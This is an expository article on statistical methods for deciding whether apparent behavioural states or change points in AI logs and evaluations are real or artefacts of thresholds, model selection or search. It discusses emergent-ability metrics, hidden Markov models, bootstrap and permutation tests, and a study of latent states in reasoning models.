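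*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the sudden jumps in ability seen as models grow come from the metric. If a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability p, and the grader requires all L tokens to be right, the score is about pᴸ. Suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 across three model sizes. On five-token answers, accuracy rises from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59. On a 20-question test, the smallest model would score zero about half the time, making the ability look absent.

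"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on four- and five-digit answers rose sharply with scale, but the number of wrong digits in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under multiple-choice grade or exact string match, two metrics that score each answer as either 1 or 0.

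In the experiment most relevant to log analysis, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created a jump in measured ability. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then scored each network by the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off. For some cut-offs, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

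They also pointed out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, so some combinations may show a jump by chance. They concluded that some of the emergent abilities reported earlier were products of the analysis, but they did not claim that language models cannot have such abilities.

Later studies tested whether sudden changes still appear with a continuous metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks against pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting text during training. Besides accuracy, it used the probability assigned to the correct answer and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. On all three measures, performance began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level.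 This is good evidence that improvement starts at a particular loss, but it doesn't show that performance jumps from one level to another. Similarly, a quality score that begins to decline on a certain date has not necessarily switched to a second state.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, came closer to testing for distinct states. They trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. In one experiment, they reset the last layers of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 80 times and trained each copy on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. With 5% multiple-choice questions, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all the copies scored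 around 25% or higher.

The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous loss. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a sample departs from the closest distribution with a single peak, rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The overall training loss of the same copies had only one peak. In some conditions the continuous loss showed groups that accuracy had hidden, so cutting scores into categories can hide real groups as well as create false ones.

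Zhao and colleagues also found that the probability of landing in the successful group often changes gradually with scale. A researcher who trains only one model of each size sees a jump at whichever size the run happens to land in the other group. This supports part of each side's case, because the groups are real but the scale at which the jump appears is partly luck.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) used continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary, instead of categories. It looked for breaks in several measures at the same point of training and interpreted their agreement as a sign of a real reorganisation. This is better than relying on one thresholded metric, but measures of the same model's text are related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

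*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) uses "phase" in a looser sense. The paper compares the probabilities that more than 1,400 training checkpoints gave to words with the probabilities from simple counts of word sequences. Across three architectures, the match was closest first for single words, then for pairs and then for longer sequences. These phases are reproducible, but they are successive peaks of overlapping curves and don't need sharp boundaries.

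The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a binary metric but continuously under a finer one. For logs, the answer depends on the claim, since users can suddenly start getting failed tasks even though the agent has not switched to a different state.

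### Steps or ramps in single neurons

Neuroscientists have tested discrete against continuous change more thoroughly than any other field. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and reports their direction with an eye movement. While the monkey decides, the firing rate of many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually rises or falls, averaged over trials. The usual explanation is drift-diffusion, in which a quantity x accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a bound:

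Δx = μΔt + noise

Here μ is the drift, which reflects the strength and direction of the evidence.

A gradual rise in an average can come from sudden steps that happen at different times in different trials or AI sessions. Suppose each of many sessions switches once from always obeying an instruction to always breaking it, at a turn equally likely to be any of the first 50. The average violation rate then climbs by 2 percentage points per turn over those 50 turns, although no single session changes gradually.

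In 2015, Latimer and colleagues therefore fitted a stepping model and a diffusion model to single trials. The stepping model fitted about three-quarters of the neurons better. In *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making"* (2016), Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues objected that this conclusion depended on unsupported assumptions about when evidence accumulates, and that the stepping model explained existing data less well than the diffusion model. Latimer, Yates and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment* that these objections concerned extrapolations their report had not made.

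Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found that the diffusion model had an upper bound at which the firing rate stopped changing, but no lower bound. When the evidence went against a neuron's preferred direction, the modelled rate fell to nearly zero and usually stayed there, while real neurons levelled off at about 10 spikes per second. The diffusion model therefore could not explain spikes late in these trials, whereas a stepping model could account for them by stepping down to a low rate.

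To measure the effect of this fault, they simulated data from the diffusion model and ran the original comparison on them. It correctly favoured diffusion in 31 of 32 simulated data sets. When they added 10 spikes per second to every simulated firing rate, the comparison strongly favoured stepping, even though the data still came from diffusion. The original authors had validated their method on simulated data without the feature that caused the error.

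A comparison between two models shows only which one fits better, and both can be wrong. An analyst could therefore wrongly conclude that separate behavioural states exist because a model with such states fits better than a smooth one. For example, if a judge's scale stops at 100 and many outputs reach that limit, a smooth model that allows scores above 100 may fit worse for that reason alone.

Single trials are often too noisy to show whether a signal ramps or steps. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* classified about half of its single trials as ramps and half as steps. The researchers favoured ramps, partly because of when the signal crossed different thresholds. A step crosses every threshold between its two levels at once, whereas a ramp crosses higher ones later.

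Recording more neurons at once reduces the noise. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (Steinemann, Stine and colleagues, 2024) recorded many LIP neurons at the same time and concluded that their joint activity on single trials follows drift-diffusion. The journal assessed the evidence as convincing. *Graded decisions in the human brain* also found gradual ramps in recordings from inside the human brain, but without a definite bound at the moment of choice.

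This favours gradual change while evidence accumulates, but it doesn't rule out switches elsewhere in the process. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* models evidence accumulating gradually until it reaches a bound, when the animal commits to a choice and the regime changes. In this model, the change of regime alters how every neuron's firing depends on the accumulated evidence.

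Researchers studying AI systems can reduce the noise more directly by saving the context at a given turn and having the model generate the next output 100 times. The share of flagged outputs estimates the flag probability at that point in that session, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Repeating this at every turn shows whether the probability climbs gradually or jumps. In a single yes/no record, the first flagged output always looks sudden, even if the flag probability had been rising for 20 turns. The method requires access to the same model version and settings as in the original session.

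### Checking whether the categories are real

The simplest check is to compute the autocorrelation of the original scores, before they were cut into categories. If it is about 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 at lags 1, 2 and 3, one step of memory is enough to explain it, even if the category labels seem to have longer memory.

Another check is to compare how well the exact score and its label predict the next score. For a Gaussian score with one step of memory and r = 0.9, a prediction from the previous score leaves 19% of the variance unexplained, and a prediction from the previous label leaves 48%. If the system had two well-separated levels with independent noise around each, the exact score would add almost nothing to the label. Real states can have memory within them, so an advantage for the exact score shows that the labels miss part of the persistence but does not disprove states.

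Another check is to move the threshold. The table shows how the mean run above the threshold changes for a Gaussian score.

| Share of scores above the threshold | Mean run, independent scores | Mean run, one step of memory with r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Suppose instead that the scores alternate between levels of 20 and 80, with a noise standard deviation of 5. Any threshold between 35 and 65 then gives nearly the same labels and runs. But if a slight change in the threshold moves the start of a bad phase by days, that start date is an artefact of the threshold.

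Real levels may also appear as separate peaks in a histogram of the scores. Two equally common normal distributions with the same standard deviation produce two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart, so real levels that are closer together can merge into one peak. Two peaks don't show that the system stays at either level for long, because a random mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce them.

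The dip test's standard p-values assume independent observations, which was reasonable for Zhao and colleagues' separately trained copies. But in a log with strong persistence, scores stay in one area for long stretches, which makes the histogram lumpy. Shuffled copies of the log cannot correct for this because they have the same histogram. The analyst should instead simulate scores from a process that has a single-peaked distribution and the same autocorrelation as the log.

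Held-out prediction compares the two explanations more directly. The analyst fits a model with separate levels and a smooth model to some of the sessions, then measures how well each predicts the scores in the rest. Both must predict scores rather than labels, because labels are easier to predict. Holding out whole sessions is safer than holding out single outputs, because an output's neighbours reveal much of its value. Because of the error in the stepping study, the analyst should also simulate logs from the smooth model, confirm that they resemble the real log, and check that the smooth model predicts them better in the same comparison.

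Finally, the analyst should generate surrogate scores with the same short memory as the real ones and put them through the same smoothing, thresholding and clustering, including any automatic choice of the number of clusters. The surrogates have no states, so if their phases are as long and distinct as those in the log, the log's phases are not evidence of states. Hidden Markov models, which infer unseen states from the outputs, should be tested the same way.

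### When categories are justified

Some behaviour is naturally categorical, such as whether a tool call returns an error or whether an agent deletes a file. Labelling these events loses little information, although their probability may still change smoothly. Refusals are less clearly categorical, because a model can answer part of a request or give a deliberately vague reply.

A threshold can also matter in practice. If an agent's work is useful only when all ten steps succeed, the operator should track completed tasks, even though that metric exaggerates changes in reliability per step. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that a metric's meaning depends on what it takes to master the task as well as on the metric's mathematical form. The report should then describe what the label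 measures. It can state as fact that the agent completed fewer than half of its tasks on nine days in March, but saying that the agent was in a failure state on those days requires the checks above.

Categories are safest when the analyst set the threshold before seeing the log and few scores fall near it. A written rule for human raters, such as "the answer reveals a customer's personal data", can meet both conditions. If many outputs fall close to the threshold, keeping the score alongside the label is easy and lets someone else try a different threshold.

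## Testing the output of models that look for states and change points

An analyst can use a statistical model to find regimes instead of cutting scores at a threshold. A hidden Markov model treats the system as always being in one of a few unseen states, each with its own distribution of outputs, and estimates the state at each output. A change-point search looks for the moments when the distribution changed. Both methods return an answer even when the log contains no real regimes, because a hidden Markov model set to two states will fit two states, and every log has some point at which the outputs before and after differ most.

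### Fitting a hidden Markov model

Suppose the log consists of flagged and unflagged outputs, and the analyst asks for a careful state and a careless one. The model has four parameters: a flag rate for each state and a probability of leaving each state. The usual fitting method, expectation-maximisation (EM), has four steps:

1. Guess the parameters.
2. Use the guess to compute, for every output, the probability that the system was in the careless state.
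3. Re-estimate the parameters from these probabilities. The new careless flag rate, for example, is the share of flagged outputs when each output counts in proportion to its probability of being careless.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising. The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the observed log.

For step 2, suppose the guessed flag rates are 40% in the careless state and 2% otherwise, and the careless state covers 21% of the log and lasts 20 outputs on average. Before the first output, the probability of the careless state is 21%. If that output is flagged, the probability rises to 84%, because flags are 20 times as common in the careless state. It is still 80% just before the second output, since the state tends to last. It then falls to 71% if the second output is clean, or rises to 99% if it is flagged. The algorithm works through the log forwards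 in this way and then backwards, so that later outputs also affect the probability at each point.

EM can get stuck at a solution that small adjustments cannot improve, even when a different starting guess would lead to a better one. Analysts therefore run it from many random starting guesses. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) used 150 for every fit in their simulations.

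### Choosing the number of states

Adding a state never lowers the best achievable likelihood, so analysts usually choose the number of states with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The two most common are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p log T

Here L is the likelihood, p the number of parameters and T the number of outputs. The analyst fits models with one, two, three or more states and keeps the one with the lowest AIC or BIC. For a log of 1,000 labels, going from one state to two adds three parameters. Adding the second state lowers AIC if the log-likelihood rises by more than 3, and lowers BIC if it rises by more than 10.4.

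Both criteria assume that at least one candidate model is close to true. Suppose a Gaussian score has no states, only one step of memory, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours. The analyst fits hidden Markov models that treat the scores within each state as independent. With 1,000 scores, going from one state to two raises the log-likelihood by about 95 or more, and a gain of 14 is enough for BIC to prefer two states. BIC therefore selects at least two states, much as splitting the same score at its median produces blocks. A one-state model in which each score depends on the previous one would raise the log-likelihood by about 830 with a single extra parameter, but BIC can only select it if the analyst includes it as a candidate.

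Pohle and colleagues measured how often this kind of error adds states to a two-state system. They simulated animal movement, with short steps while an animal rests or forages and long steps while it travels. In seven scenarios, they added a feature that the fitted models ignored. For each scenario, they generated 100 data sets of 5,000 observations and fitted models with two to five states. The table shows how often each criterion selected three or more states.

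| Feature the fitted model ignored | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers in 0.5% of observations | 100% | 70% | 42% |
| A heavy-tailed distribution in one state | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| Switching that depends on the time of day | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Differences between individual animals | 97% | 21% | 4% |
| State durations that do not follow a Markov chain | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Switching that depends on the last two states | 100% | 98% | 8% |
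| Memory within each state | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| None (the model is correct) | 63% | 0% | 0% |

Pohle and colleagues write that AIC and BIC mostly chose too many states in all seven scenarios. Their figures support this for BIC in only six. In the other scenario, where the animals differed from one another, BIC chose the correct number of states in 79% of the data sets.

The extra states fit whatever structure the model leaves out. A third state adds six parameters to these models, so with 5,000 observations it lowers the BIC if the log-likelihood rises by more than 26. That is an average improvement of only about 0.5% in the likelihood of each observation. With 50,000 observations, 0.07% would be enough. More data makes the problem worse, because no simple model describes a real log to within a fraction of a percent.

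The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) did much better. It resembles BIC but also accounts for how cleanly the model separates the data into states. It therefore favours states whose distributions barely overlap, which suited most of these simulations. Pohle and colleagues report that ICL does much worse than BIC when real states overlap, as a careful and a slightly careless state of an AI system probably would.

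AI logs have counterparts to most of the ignored features, such as outages, daily cycles and differences between sessions. Pohle and colleagues doubt that any formal criterion will reliably give a sensible number of states. They recommend also using subject knowledge and checks of model fit, and building the ignored feature into the model where possible. Their simulations do not show how often the criteria would indicate states in a system that has none, because every simulated system had two states and every fitted model had at least two.

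### Why the ordinary likelihood-ratio test fails

A more direct approach is to test a one-state model against a two-state model. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 2(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀), where ℓ₀ is the log-likelihood of the simpler model and ℓ₁ is that of the larger one. In ordinary problems with plenty of data, if the simpler model is true, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. *Separating States in Astronomical Sources Using Hidden Markov Models* (2024), a study of a flaring star, lists two of the conditions for this result. The simpler model must be a special case of the larger one, and its parameters must not lie at the edge of their permitted range.

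Testing one state against two breaks the conditions for the chi-square result. If the careful and careless states have the same flag rate, switching between them doesn't change the log, so every value of the switching probabilities fits equally well. The null hypothesis also holds if the system never enters the careless state. A switching probability is then at the edge of its range, and the careless flag rate has no effect on the fit. *MSTest* (2024), which describes software for these tests, explains that the likelihood is probably flat in the direction of parameters that don't affect the fit, whereas the chi-square result needs it to curve like a parabola around one best value.

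Fitting the model in effect searches every possible pattern of switching for the one that best matches the chance clumps in the log. The statistic is the best result of that search, which the chi-square table does not account for. Gassiat and Rousseau (2012), in *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models*, note that the statistic is even unbounded when a model has more states than the data need.

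Kasahara and Shimotsu (2018), in *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models*, derived the distribution that replaces the chi-square in long series, provided the switching probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Their result also shows that when scores are normally distributed and both the mean and the variance can differ between states, the smallest detectable difference shrinks in the worst case in proportion to n^(−1/8). Halving it takes 256 times as much data, while halving the smallest detectable lag-1 autocorrelation takes only four times as much.

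### The parametric bootstrap

Kasahara and Shimotsu also proved that a parametric bootstrap gives valid p-values in long series. It generates surrogate logs from the fitted null model and measures how large the statistic becomes by chance:

1. Fit the null model and the larger model to the real log and compute 2(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀).
2. Simulate B logs from the fitted null model, with the same session lengths as the real log.
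3. Fit both models to each simulated log and compute the statistic again.
4. Count the simulated logs whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, and call this number b.
5. Compute p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

*Estimating the distance at which narwhal respond to disturbance* (2026) used this method, with 100 simulated data sets, to test whether narwhals behave differently near a disturbance. The study computed the p-value as b/B, which, like b/m in a permutation test, can be exactly zero.

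The analyst has to fit the simulated logs as thoroughly as the real one. If the real log gets 150 random starting guesses and each simulated log gets five, the larger model will more often miss its best fit on the simulated logs. This will make their statistics too small, so the real log will look more unusual than it is.

Unlike a permutation test, the bootstrap is only approximate, because its simulations use estimated parameters instead of the true ones. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) states that the bootstrap works only if the distribution of the statistic changes continuously with the parameters, and recommends caution in irregular problems. An analyst can check a particular case by simulating logs from a known null model and counting how often the whole procedure rejects it.

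If the null model has one state with independent outputs, any kind of persistence will lead to its rejection. Kasahara and Shimotsu's framework lets each output depend on earlier outputs as well as on the state, so the null can be a single autoregressive process and the alternative can be two such processes with switches between them. Rejecting this null is evidence against one linear process with short memory, which is much closer to the claim that the system has states.

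To test two states against three, the analyst simulates from the fitted two-state model. *Are Information criteria good enough to choose the right the number* (2023) describes a variant that doesn't require fitting a larger model. For each output, the test uses the fitted model and the earlier outputs to compute the probability of a value that low or lower. If the model is correct, these probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The test measures how uneven they are and uses a parametric bootstrap to judge whether the unevenness could be due to chance. A model with too many states can also pass, because its extra states may compensate for a misfit.

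### Searching for a change point

A change-point search usually starts by trying every possible boundary. Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019), in *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection*, give the statistic for a change in the average score:

C(τ) = (mean after τ − mean before τ) / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of scores before and after the boundary τ. Dividing by the square root puts all boundaries on the same scale, because an average of five scores varies much more than an average of 500. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the last 80 of 100 scores average 0.6 higher than the first 20, C is 2.4. The search picks the boundary where C is furthest from zero.

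Binary segmentation finds several changes by splitting the log at the best boundary, then searching each part the same way until a stopping rule applies. Other methods choose all the boundaries together by minimising the sum of the scores' squared distances from their segment averages, plus a penalty λ for each change point. With λ = 0, every score that differs from both its neighbours becomes its own segment, so the number of change points depends on the analyst's choice of λ.

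Jewell and colleagues explain why an ordinary z-test is wrong for comparing the scores on either side of a boundary found this way. The search has already used the same scores to pick a place where the averages differ, so the z-statistic does not follow a normal distribution under the null. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection and Other Generalized Lasso Problems* (2016) illustrates this with 100 simulated points and one real change, in the middle. The search was set to find two change points, and the z-test gave a small p-value for both the real change and the spurious one.

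In the same example, a corrected test gave a small p-value only for the real change. Such tests calculate how often a difference this large would occur among data sets on which the search would have picked the same boundaries. Jewell and colleagues made the test more powerful by requiring these data sets to match the observed data in fewer respects. In one simulated series, their version confirmed five more real changes than the older one, with no additional false ones.

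*TUNE* (2024) points out that most of these corrections apply only to changes in the mean of a single normally distributed series. Jewell and colleagues' model also assumes independent noise, which is rarely safe to assume for an AI log. With a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5, the averages of long segments vary about 1.7 times as much as they would if the scores were independent. With 0.9, they vary about 4.4 times as much, so a C of 4 is unremarkable.

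Memory alone can produce stretches that look like shifts, as in the North Pacific. *Changepoint Detection* (2021), a study of the long temperature record for central England, therefore included a model with long memory and no change points in its comparison.

Surrogate logs can account for both the search and the memory. The analyst generates logs with the real log's short memory but no change points, runs the complete search on each, and records the largest C. The real log's largest C is evidence of a change only if few surrogates reach it. The search on each surrogate must include any automatic choice of λ or of the number of change points. If the surrogates yield three change points on average, finding three in the real log is not evidence that its behaviour changed. These comparisons suit a finished log, but a monitor that checks for a change after every new output needs different thresholds.

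### A case study: states in reasoning models

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, applied a state model to the internal activity of language models, comparing base models with versions further trained to reason step by step. They used four pairs of models. The base models in three pairs were Llama-8B, Qwen-14B and Qwen-1.5B, and the fourth pair had 32 billion parameters. All the models wrote out their reasoning on questions from four benchmarks, including GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics).

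Each reasoning trace is a session, and each sentence in it is a step. The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers the network computes, at the last token of every sentence. They used an encoder, a small neural network, to reduce these to a short list of numbers, zₜ. They trained the encoder to place adjacent sentences from the same trace close together and push apart sentences from different problems or from distant parts of the same trace.

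They then fitted a switching model to the sequence:

zₜ₊₁ = A zₜ + b + noise

The matrix A, the vector b and the size of the noise depend on the current state, and the states follow a Markov chain. With only one state, the model is an ordinary autoregressive process. The researchers fitted it with EM and chose the number of states with BIC.

They report that reasoning training gives models a richer organisation of states. The measure that rose in all four pairs is the average distance between the fitted switching probabilities and equal probabilities of 1/K, where K is the number of states. If each probability of moving to another state is below 1/K, this distance equals the probability of staying minus 1/K. For all eight models, the reported average is within 0.02 of the staying probability minus one over the effective number of states. So the measure mostly reflects persistence above chance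 and contains almost no information about which state follows which.

Correcting for chance helps the paper's case. The raw staying probability is almost the same in the two Qwen-14B models (0.78 for the base model, 0.77 for the reasoning model). But the reasoning model uses about six states and the base model three, so the reasoning model is less likely to stay in a state by chance. Rescaling for chance in the same way as the stay fraction gives roughly 0.67 for the base model and 0.72 for the reasoning model. The reasoning model also has the higher value in the other three pairs.

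### What the four controls exclude

Reasoning models solve more problems, so their states might reflect correct answers rather than training. In the first control, Harrasse and colleagues used only GSM8K problems that both models in a pair had solved. The mean length of an unbroken stretch in one state still rose from 2.18 sentences to 4.73 for Qwen-1.5B, and from 2.86 to 8.65 for Qwen-14B. Correctness therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, the control did not match the traces for length or style, which could also affect how long a stretch lasts.

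The second control shuffled the sentences within each trace before fitting the switching model. The predictive gain in the table is how much more of the variance in the next step the switching model explains than a single autoregressive process does. All figures are for GSM8K.

| Model | Mean stretch, real order | Mean stretch, shuffled | Predictive gain, real order | Predictive gain, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
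| Qwen-1.5B base | 2.16 | 1.32 | +0.062 | −0.437 |
| Qwen-1.5B reasoning | 6.12 | 2.14 | +0.049 | −0.250 |
| Qwen-14B base | 3.20 | 1.96 | +0.075 | −0.341 |
| Qwen-14B reasoning | 7.98 | 3.04 | +0.061 | −0.349 |
| Llama-8B base | 6.48 | 4.55 | +0.088 | −0.165 |
| Llama-8B reasoning | 7.82 | 3.05 | +0.039 | −0.166 |

These results reject the hypothesis that sentence order does not matter, which is unsurprising because each sentence of a worked solution builds on the previous ones. The comparison is more useful for showing how much of the stretch length remains when the order is random. For the Llama-8B base model, stretches last 4.55 sentences in shuffled traces and 6.48 in the real order. On MATH-500, the same model's stretches last 3.71 sentences in shuffled traces and 3.91 in the real order. Many of its traces probably stay mostly in one state, so stretches are long in any order.

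The shuffle also exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers trained the encoder to put real neighbours close together and did not retrain it on the shuffled data. A permutation test repeats the whole analysis, including training the encoder, on every shuffled copy. The paper also gives only one shuffled figure for each model, without a p-value or a measure of spread. Still, the encoder alone does not easily explain why the gap in stretch length between reasoning and base models was larger in the real order than in the shuffled order for all 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

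In the third control, Harrasse and colleagues retrained the encoder to bring together random non-adjacent sentences from the same trace. With five states, the reasoning models still had higher staying probabilities than the base models in all 12 combinations, so the preference for adjacent sentences does not explain the difference between the models. However, the new encoder still pulls together sentences from the same trace, which by itself encourages a trace to stay in one state. When the researchers replaced the encoder with principal component analysis, which uses no pairs, the qualitative difference between base and reasoning models remained, but the states were much less persistent.

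Fixing the number of states at five may also have favoured the reasoning models. The paper proves that a model with more states than necessary can split one state into copies that fit equally well and switch among themselves, which lowers the measured persistence. Selecting the number of states by BIC often gave only two or three for the Qwen base models. On MATH-500, with the number selected by BIC, the staying probability was 0.88 for the Qwen-1.5B base model and 0.75 for the reasoning model. With five states, it was 0.59 for the base model and 0.76 for the reasoning model. Unnecessary states would produce such a large fall in the base model alone, although the two analyses may have differed in other ways.

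In the fourth control, the researchers varied and removed a prior that they say encourages persistence. The results hardly changed, so the prior did not cause them. But according to the paper's formula, the prior adds the same amount to every switching probability before rescaling, which pulls the probabilities slightly towards being equal. There was therefore no reason to expect that removing it would reduce persistence.

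### States or smooth movement

None of the four controls tests whether the models have distinct states. A trace could drift gradually from setting up the problem to calculating to giving the answer, and the switching model would still divide it into segments. The paper and its appendices report no surrogate traces that have smooth dynamics but no states.

The predictive gain comes closest to such a test. On data in its real order, the switching model explained between 3.5 and 11.6 percentage points more of the variance than a single autoregressive process in the GSM8K and MATH-500 results. This is evidence against a single linear process. However, curved dynamics without states would also produce a gain, because several straight pieces approximate a smooth curve better than one line does. The gain was also larger for the base model than for its reasoning version in all six of these comparisons,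 so if it measured how distinct the states are, reasoning training would have made them less distinct.

Choosing the number of states with BIC does not show that the states are real regimes either. A single process may fit badly because of curvature, differences between problems or uneven noise, and additional states can absorb all of these, as in Pohle and colleagues' simulations. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson, 2025), an earlier paper, fitted a similar switching model and justified it partly on the grounds that the distribution of a single linear model's error sizes had several peaks. A mix of sentence types could also produce several peaks.

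A suitable test would fit a smooth model that includes curvature and an effect of position in the trace to the real sequences, then use it to simulate traces of the same lengths. The researchers could then fit the switching model to each simulated set and compare the results with those from the real data on the number of states, the length of stretches and the predictive gain. It would be better to simulate activations and retrain the encoder on them, since the encoder can itself introduce persistence.

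### Evidence from interventions

Harrasse and colleagues argue that the states are functional as well as descriptive. In one experiment, they kept the fitted equations but randomly reassigned them to the states. Predictions became much worse for every model and benchmark, which shows that the equations differ. The same would happen with lines fitted to different parts of a smooth curve, because each line predicts badly outside its own part. The experiment also cannot show that the states influence the language model, because it changes only the statistical model.

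In a second experiment, the researchers did change the language model's activations. Every 20 tokens, they found the state nearest to the base model's current activations, looked up the most likely next state in the reasoning model, and nudged the activations in the corresponding direction. They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the nudges, Qwen-1.5B solved 60% of 50 such GSM8K problems in at least one of eight new attempts, and Llama-8B solved 46% of 30. On the other benchmarks, the models solved between 22% and 33% of such problems.

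The comparison figure is zero because of how the problems were selected. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, it will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, and eight new attempts without a nudge will include at least one success 57% of the time. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success in eight new attempts is 15%. The paper reports neither eight new attempts without nudges nor nudges of the same size in random directions, so the size of the effect is unknown. A rise from zero to 60% may well include a real benefit. Even so, the probability of staying in a state is near 0.8, so the most likely next state is usually the current one, and most nudges would not have pushed the model into a new state.

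PrefixGuard, the most practical result, is a method that starts four solutions, scores each after a quarter of the token budget, and continues the one with the highest score. The score includes a penalty for time spent in states that often precede wrong answers. PrefixGuard was more accurate than self-consistency, which takes the most common answer among several attempts, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gain over all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. The consistency across settings is fairly good evidence that the activations contain early signs of failure, though some individual gains are smaller than the variation between runs. However, the score also includes other measures of reasoning quality, and the paper does not test a version without the states or one that uses a continuous measure of position instead.

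## What shuffled baselines show in published AI evaluations

The most familiar permutation test in AI evaluation compares two sets of answers to the same questions, from two models or from one model before and after a suspected change. Researchers also use shuffled baselines for harder questions, such as whether AI agents develop a shared language. For those questions, the result depends heavily on what they shuffle.

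### Swapping labels within questions

Suppose a model answers the same 200 questions in March and April and gets 150 right in March and 156 in April. The two months agree on 190 questions. Of the other ten, the model got eight right only in April and two right only in March. If nothing changed between the months, the correct answer to each of these ten was equally likely to come in either month, so swapping the labels "March" and "April" within any question gives an equally probable data set. In 56 of the 1,024 possible combinations of swaps, at least eight of the ten correct answers are labelled "April". The one-sided p-value is therefore 56/1,024, or about 0.055.

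This is a paired permutation test. An unpaired test would treat the answers as two separate samples of 200 and give a p-value of about 0.24, because differences in difficulty between questions would add noise. The paired test removes that noise, but only questions on which the two months' results differ affect its p-value. If the results had differed on only four questions, the smallest possible p-value would have been 1/16, too large to reject the null at the 5% level.

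Questions about the same passage are not independent, so the analyst has to swap them together. If the ten questions came in pairs from five passages, and April won both questions on four passages and lost both on the fifth, the p-value would be 6/32, or 0.19.

A small p-value is evidence that answers to these questions differed between the two months. It doesn't show that the change lasted, or that the model changed rather than the software around it. The p-value is valid only if the analyst chose the months before looking at the scores.

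Official guidance also covers statistical models for this kind of data. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's report NIST AI 800-3 recommends generalised linear mixed models, together with simulations to check power. These regressions can give each prompt and each language model its own level, so that repeated answers to one prompt do not count as independent evidence. The brand studies that Żatuchin reviews asked each prompt between 5 and 40 times, and the researchers chose the number by budget or intuition rather than by calculating power.

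### Five recurring faults

Five faults are worth checking for in any study that uses a shuffled baseline.

| Fault | Why it misleads | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A null that nobody believed | Rejecting it tells readers what they already accepted | Add a surrogate that keeps the known structure |
| Null standard deviations read as effect size | The number grows with the amount of data | Report the observed value, the shuffled average and the difference |
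| A single shuffle | The baseline has random error of its own | Average many shuffles |
| Shuffling across groups | Differences between groups look like persistence | Shuffle within groups |
| Too few units to permute | The test can rarely or never reject | Count the arrangements first, and add units instead of repeats |

### Four relations and forty answers

Żatuchin reanalysed answers to requests for Valentine's gift ideas. Google Gemini's answers included an average of 11.3 brands for a husband or boyfriend and 12.9 for a wife or girlfriend. Each group had 20 answers, which seems enough for a permutation test.

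But the claim is about gender, and the data contain only four relations. Answers about wives may differ from answers about girlfriends for reasons unrelated to gender, so when the test shuffles the gender labels, all ten answers about a relation must get the same label. There are six ways to label two of the four relations "male". A two-sided test counts each labelling together with the one that swaps male and female, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/3. The observed p-value was 0.67.

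Collecting a thousand answers per relation would still leave the minimum p-value at 1/3. Using eight relations, four on each side, would lower it to 2/70, or 0.029. Żatuchin reports the 1/3 limit next to the result and concludes only that the contrast cannot be distinguished from zero. A regression on the same answers gave a p-value of 0.089, which looks more informative but also rests on four relations.

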